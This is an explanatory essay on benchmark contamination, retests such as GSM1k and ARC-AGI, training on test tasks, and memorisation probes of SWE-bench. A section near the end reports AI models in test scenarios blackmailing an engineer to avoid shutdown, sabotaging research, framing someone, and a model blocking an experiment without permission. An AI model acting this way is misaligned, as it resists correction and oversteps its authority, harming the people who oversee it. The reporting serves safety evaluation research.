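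In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and others compared the public and final results of 120 Kaggle competitions, which covered many kinds of data and models, and found little substantial overfitting. The ImageNet retest could not rule out that all scores were inflated by the same amount. The Kaggle study makes this less likely, but the evidence is indirect because the study tested other models on other data.

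Some competitions show large gaps between public and private scores. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots those with the largest average gaps and concludes that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. These are the extreme cases, so they don't contradict the finding that large effects are uncommon.

Kaggle participants also have a reason to avoid overfitting, because prizes depend only on the private score. A company that announces a language model usually reports its score on a public benchmark, and no private score follows. Contamination is a greater risk for language models than for the image classifiers, whose fixed training set did not include the test images.

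### GSM1k: new school mathematics problems

GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, was for several years a standard test of reasoning in language models. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, usually in several steps. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote a matching set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, for the data company Scale AI. In one of them, Lee has bought six shares at $40 and wants to know the price at which selling them would earn him $24. (The answer is $44.)

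The makers tried to keep P − P′ near zero. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps, so that the mix of short and long problems would match GSM8K's. No one was allowed to use a language model. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which other people solved the problem without seeing the answer, and 1,375 of those also passed a quality audit. The team then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's too, because language models tend to do worse with large numbers.

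They then tested the match in several ways. Nineteen people tried to spot the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so can't have memorised it, scored about the same on both sets. This last check is the most direct, though both models were weak by later standards. The ImageNet retest had no comparable check, so difficulty is a much less likely explanation for a drop on GSM1k than for the drop on ImageNet.

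In the final version of the paper, the worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The pattern followed model families:

| Models | Difference between GSM8K and GSM1k |
|---|---|
| Phi (Microsoft) and Mistral | Lower on GSM1k for almost every version and size |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama | Same pattern, less marked |
| GPT, Gemini and Claude | Little or no drop; some Claude models did better on GSM1k |

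The family pattern matters because a single model's result is uncertain. At a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.2 points on 1,205 problems, and 1.6 points for the difference between scores on two sets of about that size. A drop of 2 or 3 points in one model could easily be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation when nearly every model from one developer shows the same drop.

Zhang and colleagues also found that some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems. They took this as a case of Goodhart's law.

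Some models whose scores dropped could still do more than recite answers. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The Mistral models were among the strongest open models of the time even after the drop.

### Memorisation and the small drops of strong models

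To test whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the link was loose. The rank correlation was 0.36, and one at least that strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

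One exception is a version of Mistral trained with rewards for correct reasoning steps. It had one of the largest drops but did not assign the test problems an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward training passed on information about how to solve GSM8K's problems without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models are also exceptions. They had almost no drop, although they assign the test set a high probability and their public training data contain a few GSM8K problems.

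Contamination is therefore only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers may have collected training data very close to GSM8K, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it. Similar data can produce a drop on GSM1k only if they are closer to the old problems than to the new ones, as reworded copies of the originals would be. General practice in school arithmetic would help on both sets.

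The small drops of the leading models are reassuring about their ability, but they are weak evidence that those models had not seen the test. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the old items and solves a share a of all items without help from memory. Its score on the old items is m + (1 − m)a, and its score on the new ones is a. The drop is then

m(1 − a).

A model that has memorised 16% of the items loses 8 points on new questions if it could solve half of the memorised items anyway, but less than 1 point if it could solve 95% of them. Even with every answer memorised, the stronger model would lose only 5 points. By mid-2024 the top models scored above 95% on GSM8K, so retesting them could hardly have shown a large drop.

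Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have kept the test problems out of only that model's training data. More probably, the model could solve the problems whether or not it had seen them.

GSM1k could serve as a fresh test only for a limited time. Its makers kept it private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three independent lines of open models reached 95%. Testing commercial models also meant sending them the problems, so the team held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

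### Problems newer than the model

GSM1k cost about $180,000 to make. Testers can avoid most of this expense by using problems that other people publish anyway, such as those from new mathematics and programming contests. LiveCodeBench does this with programming problems. A model can't have memorised a problem newer than its training data, unless the problem repeats an older one.

Difficulty is again a problem, because nobody has matched this year's contest to last year's. Comparing models whose training ended at different times can help separate the effect of difficulty from that of memorisation. Suppose one model's training data end in March and another's in September, and testers give both models the same contest problems from every month of the year. If the contests became harder in June, both scores should fall in June. If the models had memorised older problems, the first model's score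 should fall after March and the second's after September. A change in difficulty alone is unlikely to make the two scores fall at different dates, since both models get the same problems.

The method depends on accurate training dates, but developers often train a model in several stages, and a later stage may include newer material than the first. Like GSM1k, the method also can't detect practice on older contest problems, which may help a model a great deal with new ones.

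### ARC-AGI and its private puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten values. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting.

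The ARC Prize Foundation runs the series and an annual contest on Kaggle. ARC-AGI-2, which it released in early 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complex. It has three main sets:

- 400 public training tasks, taken over from ARC-AGI-1, which show the format and the basic ideas.
- 120 semi-private tasks for interim scores. The foundation does not publish them, but it sends them to companies' servers when it tests commercial models, so they could leak.
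- 120 private tasks that decide the contest. Competitors' programs solve them without internet access.

Every official score on the hidden sets is a kind of retest, because the tasks are new to the solver. But the sets become less reliable with repeated use. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), competitors had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Even for 10,000 systems fixed in advance, the bound in the previous section allows an error of 25 points on 100 items.

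Some systems did far worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. The drop is not evidence of memorisation, because the makers intended the new tasks to be harder. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, but the makers selected tasks partly for this reason. The result shows that people can solve the tasks, but not that they find the two versions equally hard.

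### The colour code

ARC's data files store each grid cell as a number, and people see each number as a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

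They conclude that a private set does not protect against practice on public tasks that closely resemble it. They believe such practice was helping models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but could not say how much it raised the scores or whether developers had done it on purpose.

The model's knowledge of the colour code is good evidence that it had been exposed to ARC puzzles, but weak evidence that its score was too high. Knowing that 3 means green does not reveal a puzzle's rule, and training on much of the internet will include a famous benchmark without anyone planning it. Practice on many grid puzzles makes a model better at new ones, and a test of that skill should give it a higher score. But ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar, and the foundation's objection depends on that purpose, because practice makes the format familiar.

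### ARC-AGI-3: changing the format

A retest can get around such practice by changing the type of task as well as the items. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted moves, but has to work out the rules and the goal, including what each move does. The score compares the player's number of moves with that of first-time human players, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

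In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2, and 54% with software from the company Poetiq that made it check and revise its answers. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.51% as the best verified score on the new games in ARC-AGI-3 at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

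These scores reflected a poor memory set-up in the test software as well as the difficulty of transferring from puzzles to unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. Players have to work out the rules from experience, so a model that loses its reasoning along the way is at a serious disadvantage.

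Scores rose quickly after that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September that the model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation tests models both with its standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, and with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that by 18 November GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the latest results, which the foundation released on 4 December.

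| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Tiny Recursive Model | 45% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% with adapter |
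| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% with adapter |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% standard |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, contest | Tufa Labs, contest winner | 72.56% |

Current models can therefore solve new puzzles and games of both kinds, including ones whose answers no developer has published. Memorised answers can't explain this. Practice on similar material might explain some of it, but these scores don't measure how much. The foundation published some of the ARC-AGI-3 games at launch, so developers have had months to work with the format. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. It may have scored higher on the public games because it was familiar with them or because they are easier.

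Training and specially designed software are also a normal part of competing. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 one. Its language model was not trained on the test games and learned each game's rules by keeping notes in files. But one of the selected submissions for each contest used a model that had also gone through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards.

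The foundation thinks the rise reflects more than practice. Faisal reports that it links the results to AI's recent mathematical proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, which it thinks draw on the same abilities to set goals, plan, remember and explore. If so, the gains on the games reflect a wider improvement, though the proofs can't show how much of the gain came from it. A new format gives the clearest evidence in its first weeks, before developers have time to practise. The foundation plans to release the next one, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require a solver to invent new ideas.

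## Experiments that train models towards a benchmark

Researchers can study training on the test task directly by varying a model's training and checking which scores change. Retests with similar questions can't detect it.

Language models learn mostly in pretraining, by predicting the next word across a huge collection of text. Some developers add exam-style questions and answers to that text, and others try several mixtures of text and keep the one that leads to the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic method, which ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Even the top-ranked documents resemble the questions only moderately, so the method does not depend on leaked questions.

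### Equal practice before the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every language model the same large amount of training on the test task before testing them all. Sport dealt with altitude training in a similar way. Some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, had an advantage because they had trained at altitude. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

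The researchers tried this on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Base models have finished pretraining but have not yet been through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples. The tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention exam-style material in pretraining around then. Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings.

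A newer model may score higher simply because its developer spent more computing power on it. To allow for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations in each model's pretraining, C, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They then fitted

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where r is the accuracy of random guessing and c is the level of log C below which models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

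Next they fine-tuned every model on the same material. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead almost disappeared on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from the older models, many of which had scored near chance before and now gained ten points or more.

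To check the method, the researchers created a gap using only older models. They gave copies of these models some training for the benchmark, and the copies then outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. Further training for both groups removed that lead too.

| Average lead, in percentage points | MMLU before equal practice | MMLU after | GSM8K before equal practice | GSM8K after |
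|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Practised copies over the originals | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

### Practice in a question format

Memorised answers might also have given the newer models their lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with two other benchmarks, HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Testers usually mark these by checking which answer the model rates as most probable, which is called cloze evaluation. In MMLU, by contrast, the model sees all four options and picks one.

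Under cloze evaluation, the newer models led by only 0.1 points on ARC Challenge and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the leads grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so skill at multiple-choice questions explains the larger leads better than memorisation does. Training the older and newer models equally on the MMLU material then cut the leads to 1.4 and 0.9 points. On MMLU itself, switching to cloze evaluation reduced the newer models' lead to 0.8 points. The newer models had mostly improved at the format, with little evidence of greater knowledge.

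The extra training also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Meta's Llama 2 and the Pythia research models at every level of compute, and every Pythia model scored close to chance. Qwen's pretraining had included instruction data, while Pythia's text probably contained little test-like material. After equal extra training, the three families' scores rose with compute along nearly the same line.

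The researchers also measured progress since November 2023 by how far the best accuracy at each level of compute had risen. When all models had equal practice, this rise shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. The measure covers only accuracy for a given amount of pretraining, so it leaves out other kinds of progress. Llama 3 8B, for instance, roughly matches Llama 2 70B after similar pretraining compute, but it has far fewer parameters and is much cheaper to run.

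### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models score no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly do much better. Such jumps make it hard to predict a large model's abilities from small models. On MMLU, the older models began to beat guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations, roughly the compute used to train the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

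Practice steadily lowered that point, to 5.6 × 10²¹ operations after 6,400 examples, 1.1 × 10²¹ after 16,000 and 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000. The last figure is roughly the compute used to train a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and about one twenty-third of the compute at which the jump occurred before practice. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before practice and 95% after it.

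The smaller models had probably learned some of the knowledge already but couldn't use it in the multiple-choice format. Cloze evaluation supports this reading, since scores rise more smoothly with it even without practice. The point of emergence also moved down on GSM8K, but the explanation is less convincing there because hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics as well as the format.

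### What equal practice can hide

When two models score equally after practising for a benchmark, the earlier difference between them may still have been real. If one is better at mathematics and both then study 600,000 problems, the weaker one may catch up by learning what the stronger one already knew. A score after practice estimates what a model could do with further training, which matters to a company that plans to fine-tune it. Someone who will use the model as it is needs the score before practice.

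Scores after practice seem to better predict performance on other benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. After fine-tuning, the average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. But the researchers excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning went wrong, for example because many models did not improve. They also tested no models with more than 14 billion parameters.

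The result also depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs almost no outside data. It first trains the model on one problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without an answer key, rewarding answers that match the model's most common answer to each question.

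Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher than the original on average, but the lead almost disappeared after all the models had the extra practice. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model and kept its lead. Specialised training can therefore add something that a short period of practice doesn't.

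### SWE-bench training and other Django tasks

Researchers at the software company JetBrains tested whether SWE-bench training helps with other work on the same code (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*). They collected seven public checkpoints, or saved versions of models, whose developers had trained Qwen models with 7 or 32 billion parameters on records of AI agents resolving software issues. The developers reported gains of 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified.

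Shibaev and colleagues wrote three new tests based on one version of Django, the project that supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. Each test uses the same 359 methods, which are named blocks of code within a larger unit called a class. The model's code counts as correct if it passes Django's own test suite.

- In method generation, the model sees a file with the inside of one method missing, along with a description of what the method should do. It writes the missing code.
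- In method completion, the model sees the file up to about halfway through a method and writes the rest without a description.
- In program repair, the model sees a file with one broken method and the error report from the failing tests. It has to find the method and write a correct version.

The researchers added 341 recent puzzles from LiveCodeBench as a more distant comparison. For all four tests, the model receives one prompt and gives one answer, without a scaffold. The checkpoint with the largest gain on SWE-bench, SWE-agent-LM-32B, had these results:

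| Test | Before SWE-bench training | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% | 40.2% | +33.2 |
| Method generation | 64.1% | 66.6% | +2.5 |
| Method completion | 60.2% | 55.2% | −5.0 |
| Program repair | 47.4% | 40.1% | −7.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.2% | 25.2% | −2.9 |

(Some changes differ slightly from the rounded scores.) The loss on program repair is surprising, since SWE-bench also consists mostly of bug fixes.

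Across seven checkpoints and four tests, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in 10. No checkpoint improved on all four tests. The best checkpoint, DeepSWE-Preview, gained up to 4.5 points on the Django tasks and lost 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Whether scores rose or fell depended strongly on the task. Six of the seven checkpoints improved at method generation, by 0.3 to 4.7 points, while six got worse at completion and six at repair.

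Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Each model made one attempt per item, and a score of 60% on 359 items has a standard error of 2.6 points. One checkpoint, SWE-agent-LM-7B, accounts for four of the losses, including two of nearly 50 points. The results clearly show that nothing close to the SWE-bench gains carried over to these tests, but they are weaker evidence that the training made models worse at programming in general.

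Shibaev and colleagues then fine-tuned two Qwen models on one Django task at a time, using 3,180 other methods and keeping related classes out of the test. All six fine-tuned models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tasks and LiveCodeBench, scores rose in 5 cases and fell in 13. But training on repair did improve generation, by 5.0 points in the larger model and 2.8 in the smaller. Training directly on generation improved the larger model's score by 7.0 points, so transfer between these two tasks was substantial.

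### Failures of format and of substance

A model can lose points by writing worse code or by presenting good code in a form that the grader can't read. Shibaev and colleagues compared the checkpoints' answers with the original models' on all the Django items. The share of correct answers fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. Among the items that went from right to wrong, 47.2% failed because the software could not run the answer or the answer was indented incorrectly. The other 52.8% had substantive errors, such as code that ran but gave the wrong result.

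SWE-agent-LM-7B had most trouble with format. Its score on method generation fell from 52.9% to 5.9%, largely because it wrapped its code in tags the software did not expect. The 32-billion-parameter version had similar training but still used the required format.

The researchers also reversed the conditions by asking the models to write the missing methods inside a scaffold called SWE-agent, with a limit of ten steps.

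| Model | One prompt, no scaffold | SWE-agent, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, original | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, SWE-bench training | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, original | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, SWE-bench training | 66.6% | 39.6% |

Inside the scaffold, the SWE-bench training helped the models greatly with a task it had not covered. They had learned a way of working, including how to search a project and submit a change, which is valuable to anyone who wants a coding agent. But the original 32-billion-parameter model could already write Django code, despite scoring 7% on SWE-bench. With a single prompt, it scored about the same as the trained version did in the scaffold (63.5%) when the researchers raised the limit to 75 steps.

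### Training that carries over

The best evidence for wider transfer comes from mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

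| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both greatly improved the model's mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised its scores on all eight tests outside mathematics, while imitation lowered most of those scores. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's word choices much more than reinforcement learning did, even on unrelated tasks, which may explain why the model lost other skills.

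Some of the gains may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The base model's score of 10% on CoQA suggests that it had trouble with the test's format, so a little training of almost any kind could help. Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee transfer. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 released reasoning models and found that most had not carried their gains in mathematics over to other areas, though those trained with reinforcement learning did better.

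Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell, so the gain in mathematics was a poor guide to results on other tests. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not its performance on every other task.

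Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model use some of its problem-solving strategies more often and others less. Suppose that before training, a model would approach a new type of problem with strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training then favours A and B. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, C disappears and A and B keep their relative shares, so A rises to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. If only B solves the new problem and the model always carries it out correctly, its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C works, the rate falls from 20% to zero.

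Cheng and colleagues looked for such a shift in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each before training and 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, every attempt before training compared all the pairs directly, while 11 of the 16 attempts after training used a faster search. The model may already have used the faster search occasionally before training, since a rare method can easily be absent from 16 attempts.

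A narrower choice of strategies can raise a benchmark score while reducing the range of problems a model can solve. On most of the mathematics tests, the trained models did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. On BoxNet, a planning task where success had been rare, Qwen improved on both measures, rising from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

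Leading developers train much larger models on many kinds of task at once, so these experiments probably understate how widely the gains from such training spread. When Shibaev and colleagues also ran their Django tests on commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4.1 by 8 points on generation, 13 on completion and 18 on repair. A comparison of finished models can't show which part of the training caused the improvement, but it did extend beyond SWE-bench.

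### Narrow data and the model's weights

In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training on data chosen to resemble a benchmark raises scores on that benchmark without a matching rise in general ability. They call this gain a benchmark shadow and say it can occur even without contamination.

To study the mechanism, the researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch under four conditions. One run used varied data throughout. Another used the same data with a different learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. The other two runs used narrower data for the first half of training. One of these used only a tenth of the examples, each repeated ten times. The other used examples that a language model had rewritten in more common words and standard forms.

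The experiment supports the argument only indirectly. Neither narrow set imitated a particular benchmark, and the main comparison concerns the models' weight matrices, the tables that hold most of their parameters. Zou and colleagues calculated a statistic for each matrix and treated values from 2 to 6 as a sign of healthy learning. After training, 78.6% of the matrices were in this range with varied data, 81.3% with repeated data and 77.2% with rewritten data. Changing the learning rate had a much bigger effect, leaving 61.2% in the range. Zou and colleagues also found irregularities in particular layers after training on the rewritten data, but it is unclear how much these affect what a model can do.

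Another of their experiments shows why a model's weights are a poor substitute for its test scores. When they removed repeated instructions from the training data of a model that handles images and text, its scores rose in four of five groups of tests, including one gain of 11 points. Yet the share of its weight matrices in the healthy range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%.

Zou and colleagues' evidence of uneven scores comes from released models. On DocVQA, a test of reading documents, the image-reading models AndesVL-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B had similar scores of 96.0 and 95.3. On DynaMath, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, AndesVL-4B scored 21.2 and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 65.3. A benchmark shadow would produce this pattern, but the two models differ in many ways besides their data, and Zou and colleagues describe the link as a correlation.

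### Training close to a test of conduct

Developers can also train towards a safety test. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this. The main measure was the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 22%.

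The researchers first trained the model on near-copies of the test. An AI system generated thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses that avoided the misconduct. Training on these lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open and to follow established rules, and removed the instructions before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more fully, and training on them lowered the rate to 3%, or to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

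This improvement did not extend to a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can hide the symptom a test was meant to detect without fixing the underlying problem. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

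In another set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has nothing to gain and no action to take. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples lowered the misconduct rate as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies had, and the model also did better on the broader audit.

This result also depended on a rewriting step, in which Claude revised the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. When the researchers left out that step, the rate was 19%. The comparison therefore changes both the situation and the quality of the answers. The experiments also come from one company and mainly used its small and medium-sized models.

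Later tests show that good results on the original scenarios do not guarantee good conduct in new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% for misconduct on the original scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put it in a fictional laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had reason to oppose. In 8 of 20 runs, it blocked or changed the experiment without permission, though it told the team each time. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, partly by trying them on this model, so the figure does not estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

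## What released models and their developers reveal

Companies rarely publish the training data of the models they release, so outsiders can't retrain a model without a benchmark's questions to see what changes, and have to study the finished model and whatever the developer chooses to report. One approach is to ask the model about the benchmark. If it can recite an answer that wasn't given in the conversation, that answer was probably in its training data.

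### Questioning models about SWE-bench Verified

Before OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. GPT-5 received each item's name, issue text, reference solution and tests. It then had 15 turns with each model to elicit details of the item, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model graded the replies by how much new detail about the item they contained. Since GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

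Each of the three models reproduced a reference solution or exact details of the task text for some items. OpenAI published one example from each:

- GPT-5.2 saw an item's name and part of its title, which said that a Django login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the exact check that the human programmer had added, which stops if either the username or the password is missing. The hint had not mentioned passwords.
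- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines that a fix had removed from the astronomy library Astropy, along with the comment above them. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so the model may have learned them from the library and not from the benchmark.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the name `django__django-11099`, the username bug described earlier. It returned both changed lines with the right line numbers. It was less accurate about the bug report, to which it attributed the pattern from the final fix instead of the one Grosse had proposed.

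OpenAI did not report how many items each model could recall. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated this for other models. Human experts split each issue into small pieces, showed them from most general to most specific to a model that could not see the project's code, and compared its guesses with the hidden fix. Every model tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the items, and recalled parts of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%.

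The 65% includes cases in which the model named only an affected file or function, which it might have worked out from general knowledge of the project. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified items and up to 53% of comparable cases outside the benchmark, so most of that success doesn't require memory of the benchmark.

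*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) shows how a memory test can mislead without such a comparison. It gave two models four versions of a description of a place and asked which one appeared in a public dataset. Both models picked the original more often than the 25% expected from guessing, but they did so just as often with unpublished descriptions, so they were responding to the style of the text. OpenAI reported no comparison of this kind, although style can hardly explain how a model produces an exact fix from an item's name alone.

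A model's failure to recite a benchmark item is weak evidence that the model was not trained on it. A different question might have prompted the model to recite the item, and a model can use a fact to solve a problem even if it would not produce that fact when asked about the benchmark.

### When the tests require something the issue does not mention

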